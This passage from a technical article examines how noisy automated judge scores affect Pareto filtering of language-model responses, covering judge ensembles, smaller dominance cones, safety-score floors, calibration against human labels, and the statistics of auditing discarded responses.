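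They also prove that detecting an error shared by all the judges requires evidence beyond their scores. If every judge overrates a response by 0.1, the scores are the same as if the response were 0.1 better.

In a test with 32 answers to each math problem, five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining their scores clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so these differences may not carry over to stronger models.

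### A smaller cone for cheap scores

Researchers have tested ensembles, limits on the number of candidates and MPG-DPO's confidence widths on language model responses. The remaining safeguards are proposals, and their figures below are calculated.

Ararat and Tekin suggest using a smaller cone when the first round of scores is unreliable. Their example is drug discovery, where cheap computer simulations screen molecules before expensive laboratory tests. The simulated results may not match the laboratory results, so ordinary Pareto filtering could discard one of the best molecules. A smaller cone counts fewer changes as improvements, so more molecules reach the laboratory. Ararat and Tekin note that an upper limit on the mismatch could determine how small the cone should be.

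For language models, the first stage could use a small judge, and the second a stronger model or a person. In the coding example, the first filter might count one response as better than another only if each dimension contributes at least a fifth of its total lead. B still removes C because B leads by the same amount on all three dimensions. A no longer removes E because none of A's lead comes from correctness.

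This rule helps against lopsided rivals. Suppose the rival whose true correctness score is 0.1 lower leads by 0.3 on both style and safety. Under Pareto dominance, the response is wrongly discarded if scoring errors give the rival even a tiny lead on correctness. Under the smaller cone, that lead must be at least 0.15, which reduces the chance of a wrongful discard from almost a quarter to less than 5%.

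The smaller cone also removes C less often than Pareto dominance does (44%), and each extra survivor needs a second round of scoring or a human comparison. The smaller cone can't replace a margin, because a lead of 0.001 on every dimension still counts as dominance. A user's learned trade-offs normally make the cone larger than the Pareto cone, so a cautious developer would apply those trade-offs only after getting the better scores.

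### Safety floors with noisy scores

When scores are uncertain, the filter should generally keep a response, because wrongly keeping one usually wastes only one comparison. The safety floor should instead remove uncertain responses, because keeping a dangerous one may expose an annotator to it or lead the model to train on it.

Suppose the floor is 0.7 and the safety score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A response whose true safety is 0.6 passes 16% of the time. If all eight candidates are equally unsafe, at least one passes 75% of the time. Raising the floor to 0.8 cuts this to 17%, but it also rejects half of the responses whose true safety is 0.8, such as A and B. Averaging four safety scores for each response and leaving the floor at 0.7 also gives 17%, but rejects only about 2% of the responses whose true safety is 0.8.

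A floor on the safety score can't filter out harm that the scorer doesn't detect. If the scorer misses a way to delete the database, an answer containing it passes however high the floor is.

### Calibrating scores against human labels

Calibration adjusts automated scores to match human ratings, usually by replacing each score with the average human rating of responses that received that score. This can help with cones and floors, but it doesn't help a Pareto filter if the order of the responses stays the same.

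To correct a bias that changes the order of the answers, the developer has to include its source in the correction. For example, people could pick which of two answers has better style, and a regression could predict their choices from the judge's style score and the length of each answer. If longer answers do worse than their scores suggest, the developer subtracts a penalty for length from the style score before filtering. People would have to compare the answers on one quality at a time, because an overall choice doesn't show whether the style score was wrong.

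People are also drawn to long and elaborate answers, so a regression fitted to human labels as an outside standard would preserve that bias. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in a single outside measure cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the judges. Two outside measures with unrelated errors solve this problem but can require a lot of data. For their mathematics task, Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers and would have needed about 100,000 for a useful guarantee.

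### Auditing what the filter discards

A developer can check the filter for mistakes by showing people some of the responses it discards. For example, on a random 5% of questions, a person could compare one discarded response with the rival that caused its removal. If the person prefers the discarded response, the filter was probably wrong. This check can reveal all three kinds of error, including a missing dimension, because the person judges the whole response and not just the scored qualities.

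Suppose 300 independent audits find no error. If the filter's true error rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.010,$$

so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. A single error would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 audits without an error.

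At roughly 1.30 dollars per comparison, 300 audits by crowdworkers would cost 390 dollars. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* would cost between about 1,200 and 9,600 dollars for the same number. Auditing 5% of all questions would produce 300 audits after 6,000 questions.

The limit applies to each discarded response, so the share of prompts affected can be higher. If the filter discards five responses per prompt, an error rate of 1% could affect up to 5% of prompts. Not every error matters to the user, who may prefer one of the remaining responses to the one wrongly discarded.

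The calculation also assumes the audited responses are a random sample of all discards. Two discards from the same prompt may share an error, so it is safer to audit only one per prompt. A developer who audits only the closest calls will probably find more mistakes per question but cannot use the formula to estimate the overall rate. The model and the cone both change during training, so a clean audit in the first week is weak evidence about the filter a month later.

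Annotator mistakes make a perfect audit result unlikely. If annotators choose the worse response in 5% of comparisons, 300 audits will produce about 15 apparent errors even if the filter made none. The developer can have a second person judge those pairs without seeing the first answer, and wait to use any audit answers in the cone until someone has checked them.
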